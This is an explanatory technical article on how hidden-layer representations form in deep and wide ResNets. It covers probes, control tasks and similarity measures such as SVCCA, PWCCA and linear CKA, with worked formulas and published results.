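# How hidden-layer representations develop during training in deep and wide convolutional networks

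## What are hidden-layer representations, depth and width?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the output of the layer before it. In an image classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, such as "cat" or "truck". The layers before it are the hidden layers, and the numbers that a hidden layer produces for a set of images are its representation of those images. These representations initially come from random weights and develop as training adjusts those weights. They also depend in part on the network's depth (its number of layers) and width (the number of channels per layer).

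Most of the research uses three datasets. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size, split the same way, but in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, which are larger than those in the CIFAR datasets.

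### One image, layer by layer

The standard network for this work is the residual network, or ResNet, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced in several sizes. The CIFAR-10 version receives each photograph as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

The first layer has 16 filters. A filter is a small block of 27 weights, here three pixels high, three pixels wide and three colours deep. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value by the weight above it and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same weights at each position in the image. The output is a feature map, a 32×32 grid of numbers that are high wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The 16 filters produce 16 feature maps, each of which is one channel of the layer's output.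 A single number in a map is an activation, and the place in the network that produces it is a unit.

Later layers work the same way, except that each filter covers all the channels of the layer below. A second-layer filter therefore has 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights. Its output at one position depends on a 3×3 patch of first-layer activations. Each of those activations depends on 3×3 pixels, so the output depends on a 5×5 patch of the photograph. This patch grows with each layer.

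Batch normalisation follows each convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it to speed up training, and their ImageNet classifier reached its earlier accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps. During training the network handles images in small groups called minibatches. For each channel, the method takes the activations at all positions in all images of the minibatch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each activation x with

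x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β.

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned numbers, one pair per channel, that can restore any scale and offset. After training, fixed averages replace the minibatch's mean and variance, so an image's activations no longer depend on the other images in the minibatch.

The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(x, 0), keeping positive numbers and setting negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would amount to one linear operation, so extra layers would add no expressive power.

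The feature that gives the ResNet its name is the residual connection. Layers come in pairs, or blocks, and each block adds its input x to what its two layers compute from it:

y = F(x) + x.

Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the shortcut because stacking more layers without it had made networks worse. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network without shortcuts had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on the training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. With shortcuts, a block whose weights are close to zero passes its input on nearly unchanged. Test error then fell as layers were added, from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, though it rose to 7.93% at 1,202.

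The blocks fall into three stages. The first layer of the second stage, and again of the third, moves its filters two positions at a time, which halves the height and width of the maps, and the number of filters doubles. (In the table, 10× means ten times as many channels.)

| Stage | Map size | Channels at 1× | Activations per image at 1× | Activations per image at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32×32 | 16 | 16,384 | 163,840 |
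| Second | 16×16 | 32 | 8,192 | 81,920 |
| Third | 8×8 | 64 | 4,096 | 40,960 |

Many other networks shrink their maps by pooling, which replaces each small patch with its maximum or average. The CIFAR ResNet pools only once, at the end, where it reduces each 8×8 map to its mean, leaving 64 numbers for the photograph. A final layer turns these into ten class scores, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

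### The representation matrix

To study a layer, researchers usually run a set of images through the network and record the layer's activations as a matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this as an N × D matrix for N images and a layer of D units, with one row per image and one column per unit. A convolutional layer's maps are grids, so researchers first flatten each image's maps into one row. For the CIFAR-10 test set and a first-stage layer at base width, the matrix has 10,000 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 164 million numbers. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on such a matrix, and similarity scores compare two of these matrices.

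Principal components are the most common way to summarise a matrix of that size. We subtract each column's mean and treat each row as a point in D-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. If X is the centred matrix, this is the unit-length vector v that maximises ‖Xv‖². Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. If the first accounted for 95%, one number per image, its position along that direction, would capture nearly all the variation among the images at that layer, even if the layer had thousands of units.

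### What depth and width cost

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained a large family of ResNets whose names recur in this literature. ResNet-164 (1×) has 164 layers at base width. ResNet-38 (10×) has 38 layers and ten times the base number of channels, so its three stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. The layer count follows He and colleagues' formula, 6n + 2, where 6n is n blocks of two layers in each of three stages, and 2 is the first convolution and the final classifier. The count excludes batch normalisation, ReLU and the additions at the shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues record activations after those operations too, so their charts show many more "layers" than the model's name suggests.

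Naming conventions vary across the field. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), which introduced the widening factor, uses WRN-40-8 for a 40-layer network eight times the base width. Its layer count is two higher than the ResNet count for the same blocks, so its 40-layer networks match a ResNet-38. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), "ResNet-164" means a network built from three-layer blocks, each with a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions.

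The number of weights in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, but only in proportion to its depth. A 3×3 layer with 16 channels in and 16 out has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights. At ten times the width it has 3 × 3 × 160 × 160 = 230,400, a hundred times as many, because both the number of filters and the number of channels in each filter have grown tenfold. Doubling the depth only about doubles the count. The 56-layer network of He and colleagues has 0.85 million parameters, and their 110-layer network has 1.7 million. Zagoruyko and Komodakis kept the depth at 40 layers and tested networks at one, two, four and eight times the base width. These had 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters, so each doubling of width roughly quadrupled the count. The number of activations grows more slowly than the number of weights, in direct proportion to width.

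The same arithmetic gives ResNet-164 (1×) about 2.6 million weights and ResNet-38 (10×) about 55 million. The wide network is about twenty times larger, with less than a quarter of the layers, so comparing "deep" with "wide" models often also means comparing small models with large ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the deep model classified 94.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the wide one 95.7%. On CIFAR-100 the gap was larger, 73.9% against 80.5%. Networks with different shapes can have almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (1×) reached 94.2% and ResNet-14 (2×) 94.1%. Accuracy doesn't show whether two such networks process an image in similar ways, which is why researchers look at their hidden layers.

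### Training

All these weights start as random numbers. Training then repeats the same step many times. The network classifies a minibatch, which is a random sample of the training set, and a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the correct labels. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the distance. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because a random minibatch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the full training set.

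An epoch is one pass through the training set. Nguyen and colleagues used minibatches of 128 images, so an epoch on CIFAR-10 took about 390 steps, and they trained each model for 300 epochs, or nearly 120,000 steps. To study how a representation forms, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Running the same test images through successive checkpoints produces a series of matrices for the same layer.

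Two runs of the same program differ if they start from different seeds, the numbers that determine the random initial weights and the order of the training images. A pattern that appears in one run could be due to its seed, so Nguyen and colleagues trained networks of every combination of depth and width from ten seeds in their study of representations.

The networks are also overparameterised, meaning that they have far more capacity than they need to fit the training set. ResNet-164 (1×) has about 50 weights for every CIFAR-10 training image, and ResNet-38 (10×) has more than 1,100. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones and trained a convolutional network with 1,649,402 parameters. It fitted every random label but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is chance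 level for ten classes. With the true labels and the same settings, it again fitted the whole training set but scored 85.75% on the test set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from this contrast as a puzzle to be explained. For hidden-layer representations, overparameterisation means that many different settings of the weights fit the training set equally well.

### Why units do not line up

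If two ResNets with the same architecture are trained from different seeds and reach the same accuracy, their hidden layers still can't be compared channel by channel. The numbering of channels is arbitrary, so the fifth channel of a layer in one network need not correspond to the fifth channel of the same layer in the other.

Swapping the third and fifth filters of the first convolution in a two-convolution residual block, along with their batch normalisation parameters, swaps the third and fifth feature maps. If the weights that read those maps are also swapped in every filter of the second convolution, each sum in that layer has the same terms in a different order, so the block's output is unchanged for every possible image. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the general form for a fully connected layer z = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a nonlinearity applied to each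 unit separately. If a matrix P reorders the units, then σ(PWx + Pb) = Pz, and replacing the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ gives VPᵀPz = Vz.

The channels in a 16-channel layer can be ordered in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion. For ResNet-50, a common ImageNet model, Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of equivalent arrangements at about 10^55,109. The arrangement a training run reaches depends only on the random seed.

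Two networks can also carry the same information in different combinations of units. If a layer in one network has units a and b, the same layer in another might have a + b and a − b. The next layer can still recover a as half the sum of the two and b as half their difference. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that multiplying the representation X by any invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, leaves the next layer's output unchanged. A feature such as "striped texture" may therefore exist only as a combination of many units.

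*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes which changes to a network's weights leave its function intact. If there is no nonlinearity between two layers, the first layer's units can be replaced by any invertible mixture of them, as long as the second layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. With a ReLU in between, the exact options are chiefly reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors, for instance doubling a unit's activation and halving the weights applied to it. An invertible mixture therefore holds the same information for the next layer, but a ReLU network cannot in general turn one mixture into another by changing its weights while keeping the same function. Researchers disagree about how much mixing a comparison should ignore, so their similarity scores differ.

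Renumbering the columns doesn't change the distances between images in a layer's space. Kornblith and colleagues compared how images are arranged in two networks trained from different seeds. They coloured each CIFAR-10 test image by its position on the first two principal components of a layer in one network, then plotted the same images on the first two components of that layer in the other. The colours stayed in order, so images that lay near each other in the first network also lay near each other in the second.

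The function a network computes does not determine which images its hidden layers represent as similar. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) presents networks that give identical outputs for every input, although their tables of image-to-image similarity are almost uncorrelated. One way such differences can arise is through a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, because adding it changes the layer's representation but not the output. Networks with more spare units have more room to differ, which matters for the very wide models in this literature. However, the proofs cover only fully connected networks with a single hidden layer, and the most extreme pairs came from editing weights, so how far ordinary training makes convolutional networks differ in this way has to be measured.

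## How do probes show what a layer contains?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about an image, usually its class, from the activations of one hidden layer. If it predicts well on new images, the layer must carry information about the class in a form that a simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Their probes are linear, so they can only weight the activations and add them up.

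### Fitting a linear probe

The researcher freezes the network's weights and records the layer's representation matrix for a set of labelled images. From each row h, the probe computes a score for each class,

z = Wh + b,

where W is a matrix of weights with one row per class and b holds one offset per class. Softmax then gives the probability of each class c:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Training then adjusts W and b, and nothing in the network, to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N images,

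L(W, b) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i(y_i),

where p_i(y_i) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class of image i. An image adds 0.22 to the sum if that probability is 0.8, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The loss is convex, which means that training can't get stuck in a local minimum. The result is the probe's accuracy on held-out images. The researcher repeats the procedure with a new W and b for every layer and every checkpoint.

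Flattening a layer's maps makes the probe large. A ten-class probe on the 16,384 activations of a first-stage layer in the base-width CIFAR ResNet needs 163,850 parameters. Average-pooling each map leaves 16 features, so the probe needs only 170 parameters. Alain and Bengio pooled the maps of ResNet-50. For Inception v3, another ImageNet network, they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, because probes on all the activations of its early layers would have taken up gigabytes.

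*Hypernym Bias* (2025) compares two ways to probe a network during training. Researchers can train the probes alongside the network, blocking the probes' gradients so that they don't affect it. This uses the whole training set, but the activations keep changing while the probes adapt to them. Researchers can also store the activations of several images per class at a checkpoint and fit the probes afterwards. This takes more memory but describes the network at a single point in training.

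### Accuracy across layers and epochs

Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each of the 16 residual blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The blocks form four stages.

| Stage | Features after pooling | Probe error after the stage's first block | Probe error after its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Second | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| Third | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Fourth | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

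The error fell at every block except the first block of the third stage, where it rose by one percentage point. The training loss does not require this decrease, since it rewards linear separability only at the last layer.

The trend is consistent with information theory, because a linear probe measures how accessible information is, and accessibility can rise while the total falls. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it can't contain more information about the class than the pixels do. But deeper layers can hold the information in a more convenient form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

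Part of the trend in the table could come from the probes themselves, because those in the fourth stage had eight times as many features as those in the first. But the error also fell within each stage, where the number of features stays the same. It dropped by 26 points in the third stage alone.

Later studies mostly agree. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) fitted pooled probes to a 152-layer ResNet using 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth and peaked at the end of the network. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) is a partial exception. It divided VGG-19, a convolutional network without shortcuts, into five parts and fitted nonlinear probes on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was typically highest with the top one or two parts removed.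 Probe accuracy can also plateau across many layers in very deep networks.

Probe accuracy also changes over training. In Inception v3, all the probes started with an error of about 100% and improved over two weeks of training. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy in more detail in *The Confusion is Real*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 71 epochs and fitted new probes to its four stages every five epochs. They fitted the probes on 80% of the training images and tested them on the remaining 20% and the validation set. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, without a later decline. Probes on deeper stages were more accurate, except that the third and fourth stages were almost equal.

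Early in training, the probes were more accurate than the network, which classified only 3.14% of images correctly after one epoch. A probe is fully trained on frozen activations, whereas the network's own final layer has had only a few training steps, on activations that were still changing. The hidden layers can therefore separate classes before the network's output does. The network reached 70.26% by the end of training, and the probes finished close to that. In the vision transformer that Fröhlich and colleagues also trained, probe accuracy in the early layers rose and then fell, so the steady rise may be specific to convolutional networks.

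Probes can also reveal faults that the loss doesn't show. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer fully connected network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, with a shortcut around the first half of the layers. The network trained successfully, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed layers.

### Nearest-neighbour probes

A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to train. The researcher stores a layer's activations for the whole training set, finds the k training images whose activations are closest to those of a new image, and predicts the most common class among them. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used k = 30. In a test on VGG16, k = 3 and k = 10 gave similar results.

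Unlike a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe succeeds only when images of the same class lie close together. If two classes form long, thin, parallel strips with a narrow gap between them, a straight line separates them perfectly, but many points have neighbours from the other strip.

Linear and nearest-neighbour probes can give very different results on the same network. Baldock and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate the entire CIFAR-10 training set after VGG16's first convolution, while nearest-neighbour accuracy stayed lower until the classes had formed clusters. In Doimo's 152-layer network, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class was about 20% at layer 145, 50% at layer 148, 70% at layer 151 and 83% at layer 153. Linear probes on the same network improved gradually over its whole depth, so whether classes emerge slowly or suddenly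 depends on which probe a study uses.

### Probes for other properties, and the untrained baseline

Probes can use labels other than the classes that the network learned. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) fitted linear probes for types of texture at an early, a middle and a deep layer of several networks. Accuracy peaked at the deep layer in all of them except iGPT, a generative transformer. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, and ResNet-50 to classify one of these properties while the other two varied independently, then probed the upper layers for all three.

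Probes also scored far above chance on networks that had not been trained. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. In another dataset, each image showed a large letter made of copies of a small one. Probes on the same untrained layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect on MNIST, where untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

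High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that training created a feature. The standard remedy is to fit the same probe to the same architecture with random weights and report the difference. This difference can be negative. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained linear decoders to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input patches from its outputs. In 10 of 13 networks, layers preserved less of their input on average after training than with random weights. The gaps were mostly small, though, and the largest was about a tenth of the variance.

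### Probe size and control tasks

Like a whole network, a probe with enough parameters can memorise random labels. A flattened first-stage layer of ResNet-38 (10×) has over three times as many features as CIFAR-10 has training images, which is usually enough for a linear probe to fit any labels. Testing on held-out images detects memorisation, but a powerful enough probe can still score well by doing the classification itself. In the extreme case, a whole ResNet used as a "probe" on the raw pixels would score about 95% on CIFAR-10 and reveal almost nothing about how pixels represent classes.

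Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, using the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. The representation has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They define

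selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe also learned arbitrary labels easily. Shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy.

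Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but more selective on the second, 31.4 to 26.0. On an untrained layer, they reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and the untrained one, and that probes use it. A trained layer may therefore have learned something even if probes are barely more accurate on it than on an untrained layer.

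*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind control tasks, which measure a probe's accuracy on random labels. Its own type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which suggested that the probe was unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, since the representation may make some arbitrary labels easy to learn. Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a way to check a probe.

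The test is harder to apply to photographs such as CIFAR images, which don't recur the way words do. A probe that has memorised a word's random label can predict that label when the word appears in a new sentence, but a probe trained on a random label for each image would score at chance on new images, however large the probe is.

Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. When a small probe succeeds, it is easier to credit the representation, but a small probe may miss information that is there. One argument for linear probes is that the network's next layer also starts by computing weighted sums, so it has direct access to whatever a linear probe can read. When Spiridonov and colleagues tried both small and larger probes, the larger ones recovered more wherever a layer compressed its input, but the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the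 same in 18 of 20 cases. Comparisons between trained and random weights therefore seem more reliable than the absolute scores.

Pooling and sampling also make it hard to compare layers fairly. Pooling discards where in the image a feature occurs. It also gives a probe one feature per channel, so wider layers give it more features. Alain and Bengio sampled 1,000 activations from every layer of Inception v3, which kept a quarter of some layers but less than 1% of others, and they acknowledged that they had no fair solution. Comparing checkpoints of the same layer is safest because the size of the probe doesn't change.

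### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

Probes stop being informative once they are nearly always right. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed a language model for Python constructs such as the "for" loop. Median accuracy was 65.3% before training and 99.8% at the first checkpoint, after about 0.2% of the training data. It ended at 99.9%, leaving little room to measure any change in between. In image classifiers, near-perfect accuracy can hide differences between layers. Doimo's probes for telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124 of 152, and the layers after that looked the same by this measure.

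A harder task can restore the differences. In the same network, accuracy on the 300 classes kept rising to the end. A continuous measure can also help, such as the margin, the distance between the examples and the probe's decision boundary. In Wilam's model, the median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8, while accuracy hardly changed. A nearest-neighbour probe may also keep improving after a linear one has stopped, because classes that are already separable can still become more tightly clustered.

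### Information that is present but unused

A network doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can find. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on one of three properties, probes for that property improved unless they were already perfect. Probes for the other two got worse but stayed above chance. For instance, probes could still partly decode colour from a network trained on shape, even though colour didn't help predict the label. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports a related gap in vision-language models, where probes can recover information about a diagram that the model gets wrong in its answers.

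Fröhlich and colleagues train a second set of probes on the labels that the network predicts, right or wrong. These probes measure how well the network's output can be predicted from a layer, while probes trained on true labels measure how separable the classes are there. The network's own accuracy limits the accuracy of the probes trained on its predictions.

A probe's mistakes can also hint at what a layer responds to. Probes on the second stage of the ResNet-50 often classified flatfish as men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch, so the layer probably carried information about the person as well as the fish.

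Even a probe that predicts the network's output perfectly shows only a correlation, because later layers might use other activations that vary with the ones the probe takes as input. Testing whether later layers use a representation requires an intervention, such as ablation, which removes part of the representation to see whether the output changes.

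## How are two representations compared?

A probe describes one layer at a time. Two layers can give the same probe accuracy and still arrange the images differently, so researchers also compare layers with similarity scores. A score takes two representation matrices, X and Y, for the same n images and returns a number. The layers can come from one network, two checkpoints of the same run or separately trained networks, and they can have different numbers of units. Unless stated otherwise, the formulas below assume every column of X and Y has a mean of zero.

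### What should leave a score unchanged

The order of a layer's units is arbitrary, so reordering the columns of X should not affect its score. Reordering is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the cloud of points and preserves every distance between images. Multiplying all activations by the same number scales every distance equally. Researchers generally want a score to stay the same under both orthogonal transformations and this kind of scaling.

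Similarity scores differ in whether they change under invertible mixtures of units that stretch some directions more than others. The next layer can undo any such mixture by adjusting its weights, which is an argument for a score that stays the same under them. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score can't distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. If the rows of X, one per image, are linearly independent, an invertible mixture can turn X into any other matrix of the same size with linearly independent rows, so the score must be the same whatever the network has learned. Even at base width, a first-stage layer of the CIFAR ResNet has more units than the CIFAR-10 test set has images.

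Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative amount of variation along each direction is meaningful. In a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the input varies most, so stretching the input changes how training proceeds. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar large principal components. A score unaffected by stretching gives the same result for two networks that share only their largest components as for two that share only their smallest.

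### Scores based on canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that rise and fall together across the images. The first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weight vectors w and v.

The second correlation is the highest one between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. This gives c numbers between 0 and 1, where c is the number of units in the smaller layer.

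To compute CCA, a program first replaces X with a matrix Q_X, whose columns are uncorrelated, have unit length and span the same space as the columns of X. It does the same for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Replacing X and Y in this way discards the amount of variance in each direction, which is why stretching has no effect on CCA.

It also gives directions that contain mostly noise as much weight as any others. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by removing the smallest directions first. Their method, singular vector CCA, has three steps:

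1. Find the principal components of each matrix and keep the largest ones, enough to explain 99% of the variance.
2. Apply CCA to the two reduced matrices.
3. Average the correlations: SVCCA = (1/c) Σᵢ ρᵢ, where c is now the smaller number of retained components.

One experiment tested whether a few directions hold most of what a network uses. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the output of a fully connected layer with 512 units was projected onto the 25 leading SVCCA directions. Without any retraining, the network's accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512 dimensions.

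The activations of a convolutional layer can be arranged for comparison in two ways. When Raghu and colleagues compared the same layer at two checkpoints or in two runs, they treated every position in every image as a separate data point. For a first-stage layer with 16 channels and 10,000 images, this gives a matrix with 10.24 million rows and 16 columns. Different layers may have maps of different sizes, so their positions don't correspond. To compare different layers, Raghu and colleagues used the usual flattened matrix with one row per image. Scores from the two arrangements measure different things and are not interchangeable.

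SVCCA still gives equal weight to all the directions it keeps. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing after the network's accuracy had settled. They concluded that the corresponding directions were probably noise, and that a plain average therefore underestimates similarity. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces it with a weighted average:

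PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in X, with one value per image and scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weight αᵢ is large if many units have a large component along hᵢ. As Morcos and colleagues added noise dimensions in a synthetic test with a known shared signal, the plain average fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed almost level. Because the weights come only from X, swapping the two layers can change the score. Rotating X can also change it, because the formula sums absolute values over units.

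### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships between images instead of matching directions. For each layer, it uses a table of dot products between every pair of images, called a Gram matrix:

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.

The entry K_ij is large and positive if images i and j both differ from the average image in the same direction. Both tables are n × n, however many units the layers have. To measure their agreement, we multiply matching entries and add up the products:

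Σᵢⱼ K_ij L_ij = tr(KL) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F.

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Each entry is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other. Comparing image similarities therefore gives the same number as comparing all pairs of units. Dividing this number by (n − 1)² gives an estimate of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.

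HSIC grows when the activations are larger, so CKA divides it by the corresponding values for each layer with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between two layers' centered Gram matrices, which hold the dot products between pairs of images' representations, with each matrix treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either layer is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it can change if a layer is stretched more in some directions than others. Other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity measure, or kernel, such as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which shrinks towards zero as two images' representations move apart. Most studies use the linear version.

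Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for all these scores. If two networks differ only in their random seeds, the layer most similar to the fourth layer of one should be the fourth layer of the other. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score picked the corresponding layer.

| Score | Corresponding layer identified |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
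| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Random guessing would be right about one time in ten, so SVCCA and PWCCA were no better than chance. The linear regression score measures how much of the variance in one layer a linear function of the other can predict. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score did better than chance, so differences in width may explain part of the failure in convolutional networks. The check shows that linear CKA is highest for the right layer, but not what a value such as 0.7 means or whether it is comparable between narrow and wide networks.

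### Computing CKA in minibatches

CKA is hard to compute for very wide networks. A first-stage layer of ResNet-38 (10×) produces 1.6 billion activations for the CIFAR-10 test set. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to compare every pair of layers in such networks, so they estimated CKA from minibatches of 256 images.

Averaging ordinary CKA over minibatches would give a score that depends on the batch size. The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrices, which holds each image's dot product with itself. These values are never negative and are often large, so they make two unrelated layers look similar, and they are a larger share of a small matrix than of a big one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used an unbiased estimator of HSIC. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and corrects for the means:

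HSIC₁(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

Here n is the number of images in the minibatch and 1 is a column of n ones. Because the formula does the centring itself, K and L can come from the raw activations. The program averages HSIC₁ over the minibatches before it divides:

CKA = mean HSIC₁(K, L) / ( √mean HSIC₁(K, K) × √mean HSIC₁(L, L) ).

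As the number of minibatches grows, the minibatch estimate of centered kernel alignment (CKA) converges to the value for the whole dataset treated as a single batch. Nguyen and colleagues computed the estimate from ten passes through the test set. Without minibatches, the same estimator is often called debiased CKA. It can be slightly negative when two layers are unrelated.

### How variance affects the score

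Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th component of X, and let uᵢ be a unit-length vector with each image's position along it. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ² ).

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if two components order and space the images identically, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Its weight is the product of the two components' variances, so components with high variance contribute far more than those with low variance.

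Suppose two layers each have eleven components, one with 90% of the variance and ten with 1% each. The large component is the same in both layers, and the small ones are unrelated. The numerator of CKA is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the denominator is 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811. CKA is therefore about 0.999, although ten of the eleven components are unrelated.

If the large components are unrelated and the ten small ones are identical, the numerator is 10 × 0.01² = 0.001, and CKA is about 0.001.

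Procrustes distance gives small components more weight. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. If we first scale X and Y so that the squares of their entries sum to 1, the squared distance is

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖²_F = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. If one layer has fewer units, we add columns of zeros to it. The distance is 0 for identical arrangements, and its square is 2 for unrelated ones. Unlike 1 − CKA, it obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C.

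For the two imaginary pairs of layers, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | Large component shared, small ones unrelated | Large component unrelated, small ones shared |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Linear regression, variance explained | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Procrustes, squared distance | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.001 |

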